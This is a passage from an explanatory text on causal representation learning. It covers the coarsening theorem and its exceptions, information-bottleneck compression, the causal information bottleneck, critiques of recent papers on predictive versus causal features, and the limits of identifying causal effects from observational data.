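If we set this equal to the same expression for x′ and multiply by both denominators, we get a polynomial equation in the parameters P(h), P(x | h) and P(Y=1 | x, h). A polynomial equation is either trivial, meaning it holds for all parameter values, or has a solution set of Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. For example, a line across a square has zero area, so a point picked at random from the square has probability zero of landing on the line, even though the line contains infinitely many points.

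We still need to show that the equation is not trivial. Suppose x and x′ occur only when H = h*. The two predictions are then P(Y=1 | x, h*) and P(Y=1 | x′, h*). If these were equal for every h*, averaging over h would give x and x′ the same effect, which contradicts the starting assumption. So the equation fails for some h*, and its solutions have measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs of inputs, so the union of their solution sets also has measure zero.

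Chalupka and colleagues adapted this argument from Christopher Meek's 1995 proof about faithfulness, a common assumption in causal discovery. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if every independence in the data follows from the graph. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure directly but also makes people eat more salt, which raises it by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so the drug and blood pressure are independent even though one affects the other, and the distribution is not faithful. Meek proved that almost all distributions compatible with a graph have no such cancellations. A violation of the coarsening theorem is a similar coincidence, in which a difference between the effects of two inputs exactly offsets a difference in what the inputs reveal about H.

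### An exception

A small change to the bar images produces such a coincidence. Let the horizontal bar and the hidden coin have equal influence on the target:

P(Y=1 | C, H1) = 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4H1

| Image | P(Y=1) when the image occurs naturally | P(Y=1) when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.7 |

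A horizontal bar raises the prediction by 0.4 because of its effect on Y, and a vertical bar raises it by 0.4 because it reveals that H1=1. The minimal sufficient representation therefore merges "horizontal bar only" with "vertical bar only", although Y=1 is more than twice as likely after painting the first image as after painting the second. If all four kinds of image are equally likely under the prior for interventions, the merger halves the available control, measured as causal information gain, from 0.12 bits to 0.06.

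The two predictions would still be equal if the coin were biased, because each image reveals the coin's value. They would differ if the strength of either influence changed. For example, if the horizontal bar added 0.41 instead of 0.40, the predictions would be 0.51 and 0.50, and an exactly sufficient encoder would have to represent the two images differently.

Even in the exceptional case, a representation that records both bars is both statistically and causally sufficient. An encoder loses the causal distinction only if it merges the tied cases to save space. For a yes-or-no target, an exactly correct predicted probability is a minimal statistically sufficient representation, so a network that predicts it loses the distinction in its output even when its earlier layers keep it.

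### Which ties are coincidences?

The theorem is true but nearly trivial when applied to all distributions of the required form. Two inputs almost never have exactly the same prediction, so in almost every distribution each input forms its own observational class. The theorem becomes useful when observational classes contain many inputs. To cover that case, the original version applied only to distributions that share a given observational partition. A colleague later found an error in that version, and Chalupka's group replaced it.

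In the bar-image example, suppose the horizontal bar (C) adds a to the probability that Y=1 and the hidden coin (H1) adds b, so that P(Y=1 | C, H1) = 0.1 + aC + bH1. "Horizontal bar only" predicts 0.1 + a and "vertical bar only" predicts 0.1 + b, so the two predictions tie exactly when a = b, but the images' effects on Y differ by a. Ties are rare among all values of a and b, so violations are rare too. Among only the distributions where these two images tie, however, every one with a ≠ 0 is a violation.

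Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, restate the corrected theorem. It holds fixed the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups inputs that are equally probable at every value of H. Inputs that share a class in both partitions act on Y in the same way and reveal the same thing about H, so they almost always have the same prediction. Two pictures that differ only in the position of the horizontal bar are an example. Among the distributions with these two partitions, the set that gives the same prediction to inputs with different effects has measure zero.

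The corrected theorem therefore assumes some ties and treats others as coincidences. Under the original measure, two different images are as unlikely to have exactly the same effect as confounding is to mask two effects. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) treat the existence of causes that group many detailed states as an empirical question. The assumption that such causes exist is plausible for bars that can sit anywhere in a picture, but less so for household income, where each additional dollar might have a slightly different effect.

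### One experiment per class

If the coarsening holds, all images in an observational class have the same effect on Y, so an experimenter needs to test only one image from each class. There are more than 10³⁰ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels but only four observational classes, so four images are enough. Testing an image means setting it many times and measuring how often Y=1 follows, for example by showing it repeatedly and recording whether a neuron fires. A hundred trials per image would usually put each estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, which is enough to tell 0.35 from 0.65. Four hundred trials in total would therefore probably be enough to find both causal classes.

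Chalupka and colleagues tried this in a simulation called GRATING. They generated images with at most one bar of each kind and about 3% random noise pixels, and used the theorem to give every image a causal label. They then trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict the labels. To find out what the network had learned, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it to the other causal class, then used the true model to check whether the causal class had actually changed. Almost 40% of the first changes failed. They added the altered images and their correct labels to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the test. After 20 rounds, only about 6% of the changes failed, and the network had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while leaving vertical ones alone.

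The high initial error does not contradict the theorem, because the labels for the natural images were correct. The network had fitted them with a rule that failed on altered images, much as other classifiers can fail after small adversarial changes. The improvement came from further experiments, which are not counted in the saving of one experiment per class. Those experiments are free in a simulation but can be expensive elsewhere. When Chalupka and colleagues applied the same procedure to handwritten digits, each round needed human judgments of 10,000 altered images, with five annotators per image.

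### Grouping the effects

The 2016 paper by Chalupka and colleagues extends the theorem to targets that are as detailed as the inputs, such as recordings from many neurons. Two outcomes y and y′ belong to the same causal class if P(y | do(x)) = P(y′ | do(x)) for every input x. The paper states the coarsening result for both causes and effects, but it fixes the observational partitions in advance, as the original theorem did, so it needs the same correction. Huang and colleagues report that the corrected argument also covers effects.

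To illustrate the grouping, Chalupka and colleagues simulated 100 neurons. In half of them, a horizontal bar triggered a pulse and a vertical bar triggered a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the images and produced a rhythm of their own about half the time. An algorithm received 10,000 images and responses and grouped the responses by how probable each was after each image. It recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. Its groups did not depend on the irrelevant rhythm, which would have stood out in any grouping by appearance. Because the experimenter set the images, the result supports the grouping method but does not test whether observational classes respect causal ones.

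Requiring exact equality can produce odd classes. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, give an invented example about smoking and age at death. Making someone a Marlboro smoker gives them a 2.6% chance of dying before 50 and a 2.6% chance of living past 90. For other brands both chances are 2.4%, and for non-smokers both are 0.1%. The definition puts early death and very long life in the same class because they are equally likely under every intervention. It also separates Marlboro from other brands because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

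Kinney and Watson propose grouping causes and effects by their value to an agent instead. In their example, both kinds of smoking are worse than not smoking, so they fall in one class, while early death and long life have different utilities and remain separate. They prove a coarsening theorem for the causes in this scheme too, again with exceptions of measure zero. What a representation has to preserve then depends on the agent's goals, and it may omit the distinction between two bad options.

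### What binning does to the guarantee

For continuous outcomes, such as income, Huang and colleagues divide the outcome's range into a finite number of bins and treat two inputs as equivalent if each bin has the same probability given either input. The proof is then much the same, with bin probabilities in place of P(Y=1 | x, h).

The guarantee now applies only to the binned outcome. Suppose the bins for a change in income are "less than $5,000" and "$5,000 or more". A training programme that raises everyone's income by $1,000 and one that raises it by $4,000 have the same effect on the bins, so a causally sufficient encoder may merge them. Narrower bins would separate the two programmes, but they would also leave less data in each bin and make the probabilities harder to estimate.

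Continuous inputs are a bigger problem, and binning the outcome does not solve it. Suppose that the bars can have any shade from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The hidden variable H1 is uniform between 0 and 1, the vertical bar's shade s equals H1, and the horizontal bar's shade c is independent of it. With P(Y=1 | c, H1) = 0.1 + 0.3c + 0.5H1, the two quantities are

P(Y=1 | X=x) = 0.1 + 0.3c + 0.5s

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = 0.35 + 0.3c

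An image with only a black horizontal bar and an image with only a vertical bar of shade 0.6 both give a prediction of 0.4, but their effects are 0.65 and 0.35. Changing the coefficients changes which shades tie but does not remove the ties, because a single number cannot record two independent shades. The minimal sufficient representation therefore generally loses causal distinctions here, even without specially chosen coefficients. Using more bins for a richer outcome would help, since tied inputs would then have to match on more probabilities.

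Huang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a finite number of classes. Digital images do have finitely many shades. With 256 shades for each bar, there are 65,536 combinations, and for almost all coefficients no two combinations give the same prediction. But these predictions all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so neighbouring predictions differ by only about 0.00001 on average. The theorem applies only because of these differences, which would take billions of observations of each image to detect.

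The recorded input may also be too coarse even before it is encoded. Eberhardt uses the example of total cholesterol, which adds together HDL and LDL, two components with opposite effects on heart disease. The effect of raising someone's total cholesterol depends on which component goes up. If a dataset contains only the total, no encoder can recover the separate components. Chalupka and colleagues describe the consequences of such lumped measurements for their theory as an open question.

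### When the target causes the input

If Y causes X and X has no effect on Y, as when measles (Y) causes a rash (X), the theorem's conclusion is still true but has no practical value, because a constant representation is already causally sufficient.

The causal direction can depend on how we define the target, even in a single dataset. An annotator's label for a handwritten digit is an effect of the image. But if Y is the digit the writer meant to write, Y is a cause of the image, and adding a stroke to the image afterwards does not change Y.

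Medical records often contain both causes and symptoms of a disease. Suppose smoking raises the odds of a disease from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. The disease can cause a cough, so observing a cough doubles the odds and observing none halves them. A smoker without a cough and a non-smoker with one then both have odds of 1 in 8, or a probability of about 11%. A minimal sufficient representation merges them, even though only the smoker could have lowered their risk by not smoking. The example needs no hidden confounder, because the cough is evidence of the disease without being a cause of it. Such a record falls outside the theorem's assumptions, but a similar polynomial argument suggests that exact ties of this kind are rare when the variables are discrete.

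### Finite samples

The theorem assumes that the observational probabilities are known exactly. In a real dataset, most images occur once, with one outcome, so there is no frequency to calculate. A model has to estimate P(Y | X=x) by generalising from other inputs, and a clustering algorithm then groups estimates that are close enough to count as equal.

Kinney and Watson point out that the standard algorithm often compares only the average outcome for each input. Equal averages are necessary but not sufficient for equal distributions. For example, an investment that always returns $50 has the same average return as one that returns nothing or $100 with equal probability, but the second is riskier.

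The number of clusters also matters, because with too few the algorithm has to merge inputs with different predictions, and the theorem does not cover those mergers. Huang and colleagues applied the method with two, three and four clusters to data from the National Supported Work programme, a randomised trial of job training in the United States. With two clusters, the algorithm mainly separated younger people who had received training from older people who had not, and education played little part. With three or four, education became more important.

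Near-ties are also far more common than exact ones. If a and b in the formula for the bars are drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.45, they are never exactly equal, but they are within 0.01 of each other about 4% of the time. In those cases, a moderate sample would not distinguish the two images, and any pressure to compress favours merging them. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate partitions exist, in which large parts of each class have nearly the same average probabilities. Their result concerns observational probabilities, so it does not imply that inputs with nearly equal predictions have nearly equal effects.

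### Coincidences by design

Kinney and Watson note that results of this kind matter only to someone who accepts Lebesgue measure as the distribution over possible distributions. Accepting it amounts to assuming that the parameters were not tuned to satisfy any exact relation. That assumption may be reasonable for a barometer, but it is much less reasonable for systems that people have designed, or that evolution has shaped, to keep an outcome constant.

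Suppose a farmer irrigates dry fields just enough for them to yield as much as wet ones. Irrigation then does not predict yield, so a constant representation is statistically sufficient for someone who records only irrigation. But turning off the water would ruin the crop on the dry fields. Chalupka and colleagues include a table of probabilities with this structure among their counterexamples, where the observational partition is coarser than the causal one, and describe it as a case that requires careful tuning. The farmer does this tuning by giving dry fields the water they need. Evolution has produced a similar case in shivering. People who shiver in the cold may have much the same body temperature as people who are warm and still, yet stopping the shivering would make their temperature fall.

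Real regulation is imperfect, so the tie will rarely be exact, but it can easily be too close for a sample to distinguish from an exact one. Testing one input per class would not expose the problem either, because the procedure assigns the measured effect to every other member of the class. Testing several dissimilar inputs from the same class takes more experiments, but it can reveal that the class merges inputs whose effects differ under intervention.

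## What compression discards

The coarsening theorem covers encoders that lose no information about Y, but trained encoders usually lose some. According to *Domain Feature Collapse*, real training may not produce a minimal sufficient representation, but it always compresses X somewhat, so Z contains less information than X. This is harmless if the lost bits only describe noise pixels or the positions of the bars, but it matters when the encoder has too little capacity to keep everything that predicts Y and has to merge inputs that should get different predictions.

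### Fewer values than classes

Suppose a deterministic encoder of the bar images can use only a few values. For each number of values, the table shows the code that keeps the most information about Y. The four kinds of image are equally common in both the data and the prior over interventions.

| Values allowed | What the most predictive code separates | I(Z;Y) in bits | I_c(Y given do(Z)) in bits |
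|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All four kinds of image | 0.280 | 0.066 |
| 3 | No bars, one bar of either kind, both bars | 0.266 | 0.033 |
| 2 | Vertical bar, no vertical bar | 0.189 | 0 |

Reducing the code from four values to three loses 5% of the predictive information and half of the control. The merger that loses the least predictive information joins the two classes with the closest predictions, 0.4 and 0.6. These are the images with only a horizontal bar and those with only a vertical bar, whose effects are 0.65 and 0.35. A two-value code keeps the information about the vertical bar, the better predictor of the two, and provides no control.

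The second-best two-valued code separates images with no bars from all the others. It keeps 0.172 bits about Y and provides 0.022 bits of control, a third of the maximum. Giving up 0.017 bits of prediction would therefore gain some control, but the ordinary objective does not reward this trade.

### A merger that costs almost nothing

It would be reassuring if a small loss of predictive information always meant a small loss of control. It doesn't. Let the two influences on Y be almost equal:

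P(Y=1 | C, H1) = 0.1 + 0.39C + 0.41H1

The predictions for the four kinds of image are now 0.1, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9. These all differ, so an exactly sufficient encoder keeps all four classes apart. An encoder that merges the two middle classes loses only 0.00014 of the 0.266 bits the image contains about Y. But painting an image with only a horizontal bar gives Y=1 a probability of 0.695, compared with 0.305 for an image with only a vertical bar. Merging these two kinds of image cuts the causal information gain from 0.113 bits to 0.056.

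The merged code also needs half a bit less to describe the input, so the information bottleneck selects it over the four-class code unless β is above about 3,500. Reliably detecting the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 would take roughly 10,000 images of each kind, but an experimenter who painted the two images could tell their effects apart after a few dozen trials.

If the predictions in the example are 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ, merging them loses about 1.44δ² bits of predictive information, so halving the gap divides this loss by four. The loss of control stays at about half. Therefore, no tolerance for lost predictive information, however small, can limit the loss of control for every distribution. For a given distribution, a tolerance is safe if it is below the smallest predictive loss that any harmful merger causes. But finding such a tolerance requires knowing which mergers are harmful,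 which requires knowing the effects of the inputs.

### Compressing for control

If the effects are known or computable, the encoder can be trained on them directly. The causal information bottleneck of Simoes and colleagues replaces I(Z;Y) with the causal information gain, as described earlier. In their experiments they write the objective with a weight γ between 0 and 1, and minimise

(1 − γ) I(X;Z) − γ I_c(Y | do(Z))

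As γ rises from 0 to 1, the objective shifts from compression alone to control alone. For the nearly tied bar images, encoding only the horizontal bar takes 1 bit and provides all 0.113 bits of control. This code compresses more and provides more control than the three-class code.

The compression term needs only the distribution of the inputs and the encoder. The control term needs P(y | do(X=x)), which Simoes and colleagues compute by backdoor adjustment. This requires a set of observed variables W that X does not affect and that blocks every path by which common causes could connect X and Y. The effect of an input is then

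P(y | do(X=x)) = Σ_w P(w) P(y | x, w)

Two strains of mice may differ in both body mass and mutations. A mutation more common in the lighter strain then predicts low body mass even if it has no effect on it. The formula compares mice within each strain, then averages the results, weighting each strain by its share of the whole population rather than its share of the mutation's carriers.

Averaging these effects with the weights p*(x | z) from the earlier definition of do(Z=z) gives

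P(y | do(Z=z)) = Σ_w P(w) Σₓ P(y | x, w) p*(x | z)

Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the observational distribution, the encoder and the chosen prior, so the algorithm can recompute the objective after each change to the encoder without a new experiment.

The encoder is a table of probabilities q(z | x), with one row for each input. The usual algorithm for the ordinary bottleneck depends on a property of mutual information that causal information gain lacks, so Simoes and colleagues use gradient descent instead. Each step changes the table in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. This may leave a row with negative entries or a sum other than 1, so the algorithm then replaces each row with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

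Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the encoder raises the objective although a better encoder exists elsewhere. For the two harder problems, the algorithm therefore sometimes tries a random jump. It always accepts a jump that lowers the objective, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls by 1% per step, so the algorithm becomes less likely to accept jumps that raise the objective. Simoes and colleagues also run several optimisers for each problem and penalise encoders that leave some of their values unused, a common kind of local minimum.

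### Three small experiments

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems for which they knew the right answer at γ = 1.

In the simplest case, Y depends on whether a number X is odd or even, with some noise and no confounding. The encoder has two output values and should keep the parity, which it did in 100% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck also found the parity, as expected without confounding.

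The next system adds strong confounding. In it, Y = W + (X₁ + X₂)N, where X₁ and X₂ are 0 or 1, N is a random switch, and W is a confounder, either 0 or 3, that also influences X₁. The inputs affect Y only through their sum, so a three-valued encoder should keep the sum. The causal bottleneck found this encoding in 98% of runs.

In the third system, the mice, Y is body mass and the encoder compresses four possible mutations into four values. Having just one of the first two mutations adds 1 to body mass. Having both adds 4, or only 3 if the mouse also has the third mutation, which protects against the combination but does nothing by itself. The fourth mutation has no effect. The strain affects both body mass and the frequency of the third and fourth mutations. The causal bottleneck separated the four possible effects (0, 1, 3 and 4) in 95% of runs. The resulting encoder shows when the third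 mutation matters, which is hard to see from the raw probabilities.

In all three systems, more weight on control never led to less control, and γ = 0 led to complete compression.

The ordinary bottleneck did not find the correct encoding in either confounded system. Its mouse encoder left out the protective effect of the third mutation and used the freed value to distinguish mice with the third and fourth mutations but neither of the first two. The mutations in these mice have the same effect on body mass as those in other mice without the first two, but 84% of these mice belong to the lighter strain.

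Simoes and colleagues give the equations and frequencies needed to check why. The protective effect is strong, but only 9% of mice have both of the first two mutations, so keeping it would add about 0.055 bits about body mass. The hint about the strain reflects a weak correlation, but it applies to far more mice and adds 0.058 bits, so keeping it scores slightly higher under the ordinary objective.

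The failure on the addition problem is less convincing. The ordinary bottleneck separated (X₁=0, X₂=1) from (X₁=1, X₂=0), although they have the same sum, and merged the first with (0, 0). According to the printed equations, this encoder keeps about 0.53 bits about Y, while the true sum keeps about 0.61. Perfectly optimising the ordinary objective would therefore also have produced the sum. The search apparently stopped at a local minimum, so the result is evidence of a weak optimiser more than of a flawed objective.

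These experiments are much simpler than training a network on photographs. The inputs were discrete, with only 16 combinations of mutations. The algorithm was given exact probabilities instead of samples, and an encoder with as many values as there were distinct effects. Simoes and colleagues leave continuous variables and larger problems to future work, where they expect local minima to need more attention.

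The more basic restriction is that the method needs an adjustment set. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that the method doesn't require the full causal graph. But someone still has to know which variables to adjust for and have measured them. For the bar images, that variable would be the hidden coin. Recording the coin would still not be enough, because an image with a vertical bar never occurs naturally when H1=0, and the formula needs P(y | x, w) for that combination. Similarly, by the addition problem's printed equations, (0, 1) never occurs with W=3, so the effect of (0, 1) depends on a further assumption.

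### Does prediction favour the wrong part of a system?

The bar-image and mouse examples have an external target Y. Models of physical systems, videos or text often have no such target and learn to predict the next state of everything they observe. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026), a preprint from May, claims that such training systematically favours the wrong features. According to the abstract, this is a structural property of the predictive objective, which would make the result far more general than a few confounded examples.

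Liu divides the observed state into a system s, which the modeller cares about, and everything else, e. Liu calls e the environment, but "surroundings" avoids confusion with environments in the sense of data sources. In the worked example the two develop as

sₜ₊₁ = 0.05sₜ − 0.90eₜ + noise with variance 0.05

eₜ₊₁ = 0.98eₜ + noise with variance 0.10

The encoder computes one number, zₜ = aₛsₜ + aₑeₜ, with weights whose squares sum to 1. A second model predicts zₜ₊₁ from zₜ, and the loss is the mean squared error. Liu defines the causal encoder as the one that keeps only the system (aₛ = 1, aₑ = 0), and proves that other encoders can have a lower loss.

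They can, but the loss is not divided by the variance of z, so an encoder can lower its error by producing a number that hardly varies. Fixing the length of the weights prevents them from shrinking to zero, but s and e have a correlation of −0.97 here, so adding them in nearly equal parts still cancels most of their variation. Recomputing Liu's example gives the following.

| Encoder | Weight on system | Weight on surroundings | Variance of z | Error | Share of variance predicted |
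|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92.5% |
| Surroundings only | 0 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96.0% |
| Lowest error | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |
| Lowest error relative to variance | −0.48 | 0.88 | 4.44 | 0.117 | 97.4% |

The encoder that Liu calls optimal predicts almost nothing about its own future. Its error is low because its output varies little. Liu notes in the supplement that the encoder's direction, 43.7 degrees from the system axis, is essentially the direction of least variance, and takes this as a sign that prediction and compression reinforce each other. A simpler explanation is that the loss mostly measures variance. Measuring the surroundings in different units would also change the result, because it would change their variance.

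The optimal encoder also puts slightly more weight on the system than on the surroundings. According to the theorem in the main text, every optimal linear encoder in the constructed dynamics puts more weight on the surroundings. The formal version in the supplement requires only that the optimum differ from the system axis, which it does in this example. Other numbers could satisfy the stronger version, for instance if the two processes were unconnected and the surroundings were less noisy than the system, but that would again reward low variance.

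Part of Liu's argument holds if the loss is divided by the variance. The best encoder then puts most of its weight on the surroundings and predicts 97.4% of its own variance. Although a theorem is hardly needed to show it, Liu is right that training a model only to predict something predictable does not favour the part of the world the modeller cares about.

It is much less clear that the surroundings are the non-causal part. Raising e by 1 lowers the next value of s by 0.90, while raising s by 1 raises it by only 0.05. If the target is the next state of the system, the causally sufficient one-number representation is 0.05s − 0.90e, which is almost entirely the surroundings. Nothing confounds the relationship, since the encoder receives both variables and the noise is independent of them. In the supplement, the best encoder for this target is almost pure surroundings, with an error of 0.050,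 which is just the noise, against 0.174 for the system alone. Liu counts this as a particularly sharp failure, but it is the correct answer under the definition in terms of interventions.

The neural experiments are also inconclusive. Liu trained small networks on 539 settings of the two-variable dynamics, with five random starts for each setting (2,695 runs). "Causal fidelity", the system's share of the encoder's sensitivity to its inputs, averaged 0.49 and exceeded 0.70 in only 2.5% of runs. But 0.49 means nearly equal sensitivity to both parts of the input, and an encoder pointing in a random direction would average 0.5. The networks' error was 99.3% below that of the best linear encoder, but the description of the training mentions no constraint on the scale of the output. Without one, a network can reach zero error by outputting a constant.

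Liu reports that with 10, 50 and 100 surrounding variables, the optimal linear encoder ignores the system completely, with a fidelity of about 10⁻⁸. The reported figures imply an average optimal error of about 0.10. But in four of the twelve stated configurations, the coupling is so weak that the system's variance is below 0.06, so keeping only the system would give an error below 0.06. The reported optimum therefore cannot be right for the setup as described.

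A last experiment used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on a nonlinear oscillator. Some networks had to predict both the oscillator and its surroundings, and others only the oscillator. Liu classified a network as dominated by the surroundings if its best hidden unit for tracking the surroundings was more accurate than its best unit for tracking the oscillator. This was true of 55% of the networks that predicted both and 24% of the others, but Liu acknowledges in the supplement that most of these cases were near-ties. If the surroundings must be tracked at least 5% better than the oscillator, the counts fall to 1 of the 51 networks that predicted both and none of the 49 others.

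Liu considers the networks' errors under a shift to be better evidence. When the noise in the surroundings doubled and they returned to their average faster, the median error of the networks that also predicted the surroundings rose by a factor of 1.82, while that of the other networks stayed the same. But if the error covers both outputs, the added noise alone would raise it by a factor of about 1.92, even for a perfect model. The comparison therefore reflects the difference in what the networks had to predict and reveals little about their representations.

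### When shortcuts become expensive

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that pressure to compress can favour causal features, provided the data come from enough different environments, which is almost the opposite of Liu's view. A feature whose relationship with the target keeps changing is less useful for compression, because the model has to encode each exception.

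They measure the cost as code length. If a model assigns probability p to the outcome, recording it takes −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts better compresses the data better. In their minimal example, a target Y always equals the feature X₂. A second feature, X₁, equals Y in one context and its opposite in the other, and the model cannot observe the context.

Suppose the second context makes up 10% of cases. A rule based on X₁ is right 90% of the time and needs at least 0.47 bits per case, or about 470 bits after a thousand cases. A rule based on X₂ needs only the bits it takes to learn it, and under standard assumptions that number grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. X₂ therefore eventually becomes the better choice, however few bits X₁ took to learn.

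A model might avoid the errors by storing a correction for each environment, but the corrections also take up space. Dittrich and Kinne infer that there is a crossover beyond which the stable rule takes fewer bits than the shortcut and its corrections. For illustration, if a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe plus 10 bits for every environment, and a stable rule takes 200 bits, the shortcut is shorter with fewer than 15 environments and the stable rule is shorter with more than 15. The crossover comes later when each correction takes fewer bits, and Dittrich and Kinne accept that a model under almost no pressure to save space may keep its shortcuts however long it trains.

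That example favours the stable feature, since X₂ predicts Y perfectly. The horizontal bar is a much weaker predictor than the vertical one, so the training environments must weaken the vertical bar's predictive value more before an encoder does better by keeping the horizontal one. Suppose someone has replaced the natural vertical bars in some training images with bars stamped on at random, and the encoder cannot tell which images these are. An encoder that can keep only one bar does better with the horizontal one once stamped images make up more than 40% of the data. If it can use any two-valued code, the horizontal bar is the best choice only above about 57%. Below that, the best code for prediction still loses some or all of the control.

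So the argument works on the bar images only with enough variety of the right kind. Dittrich and Kinne explicitly assume that the world consists of roughly independent mechanisms, that the environments change these mechanisms separately, and that space or energy is limited. They treat the first two assumptions as empirical premises about particular environments, which information theory cannot establish.

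Animals may come close to meeting these conditions because they move. When an animal turns its head, the lighting and background change but the object stays the same, which breaks accidental correlations between them. Dittrich and Kinne regard data augmentation, where engineers crop, recolour or blur training images, as an artificial substitute. The stamped bars are one example. But an engineer who stamps vertical bars at random and keeps the labels must already believe that vertical bars have no effect on Y. Compression then relies on causal knowledge that the engineer supplied.

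Most of the evidence that Dittrich and Kinne cite comes from existing work on brains and neural networks, and they propose experiments to test the mechanism directly. In one, researchers would flip the shortcuts, leave the stable features unchanged, and measure whether the excess code length grows in proportion to the number of environments. Dittrich and Kinne also say that a correlation below 0.2 between compression efficiency and robustness across controlled shifts would count against their account.

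Even if those tests succeed, a stable feature may not be a cause. Dittrich and Kinne list several stable features that are not causes, including symmetries, artefacts of a measuring device and the effects of a confounder that behaves the same way everywhere. If a thousand laboratories recorded bar images with different cameras and amounts of pixel noise, but the same hidden coin produced the vertical bars in all of them, the vertical bar would never produce an exception. An encoder with room for only one bar would keep the vertical one, however many more laboratories joined.

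## What observational data can and cannot identify

An encoder that keeps both bars keeps the cause of Y, but it does not show which bar to paint to change Y. Recording more images would not help, because different causal models can generate exactly the same data, as with the storks and the birth rates.

### Four models of the same data

So far, the hidden coin H1 has produced the vertical bar and also raised the probability that Y=1. Suppose instead that the coin only produces the bar, and the bar raises the probability. In natural images the coin and the bar always agree, so nobody who only watches could notice the difference. The same swap is possible for the horizontal bar and its coin, H2. That gives four models. In all of them, the four kinds of natural image predict Y=1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, but the models differ in what happens when someone sets the image:

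| Bars that affect Y | P(Y=1) | Set: no bars | Set: horizontal only | Set: vertical only | Set: both bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0.1 + 0.3C + 0.5H1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Vertical | 0.1 + 0.3H2 + 0.5S | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.1 + 0.3C + 0.5S | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 + 0.3H2 + 0.5H1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Models that imply the same distribution of the observed variables are observationally equivalent. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, call a causal quantity identifiable within a set of models if observationally equivalent models in the set always give it the same value. The probability of Y=1 after painting only a vertical bar is 0.35, 0.75, 0.6 or 0.5, depending on the model, so it is not identifiable within this set of four. It becomes identifiable if we have a reason to exclude three of them.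 The definition assumes unlimited data, so even an identifiable quantity may be hard to estimate from a finite sample.

The encoder that keeps both bars is causally sufficient under all four models. The coarsening theorem doesn't favor any of the models either, since each one only merges observational classes. Painting a single vertical bar in a few hundred trials would distinguish the four probabilities and settle which model is right. In general, one experiment per observational class is enough if the coarsening holds.

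A better head would not solve the problem. Two causal models can produce the same observational distribution but different effects, so a function that computed effects from that distribution alone would have to return two different numbers for the same input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) applies this standard argument to encoders and heads.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

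Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that such ambiguity is common even outside hand-made examples. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which has an observational layer (what does a symptom indicate about a disease?), an interventional layer (would taking an aspirin cure a headache?) and a counterfactual layer (did the aspirin stop a headache that has already gone?).

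The interventional layer collapses to the observational layer for a model if every model with the same observational distribution also has the same interventional distributions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formally restates the causal hierarchy theorem that the set of models for which a higher layer collapses to a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero.

The coarsening theorem has the same "almost always" form. The two results are compatible because a representation can keep every causal distinction even if the data do not show which of its distinctions are causal.

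*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions, the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones. This result holds even if we reject Lebesgue measure, which may be a poor guide to systems that people have designed.

Even when two variables are uncorrelated, we cannot tell from observational data alone whether one affects the other. Suppose X and Y look like two independent fair coins. X might have no effect on Y, so that P(Y=1) stays at 0.5 however X is set. Alternatively, a hidden fair coin U might determine X, with Y a fair coin flip when X=U and Y=1 when X≠U. Without intervention, X always equals U, so the data would look the same. But setting X to 1 makes it differ from U half the time, which raises P(Y=1) to 0.75.

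*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) presents a family of models with n variables in which a description of constant length is enough to answer the observational questions, but answering the interventional questions requires a number of bits that grows with n². This is a worst case, so it does not show how large the gap is in ordinary systems.

### Expressive networks do not escape the theorem

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, distinguish whether a neural network can represent the true causal model from whether it can learn that model from observational data. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, but this does not guarantee that it will learn the true model from its data.

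Xia and colleagues define a neural causal model, in which a network computes each variable from its parents and from noise. Two networks can share a noise term to represent a hidden confounder. They prove that for every structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it exactly on all three layers.

They also prove that the hierarchy theorem still applies. A class of networks that can represent any causal model contains a network for each of the four bar-image models, and all four fit the data equally well. Training might arrive at any of them, or at another model that fits, and making the networks larger does not remove the incorrect ones.

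Restricting the class of networks does help. Someone who knows the causal graph can consider only networks that respect it. Xia and colleagues provide an algorithm that determines whether the graph and the data together identify a given effect and, if so, estimates it. For the bar images, a graph with an arrow from the horizontal bar to Y, none from the vertical bar, and a hidden confounder behind only the vertical bar would be enough. But the graph has to come from a source other than the recorded images.

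### What the theorems leave open

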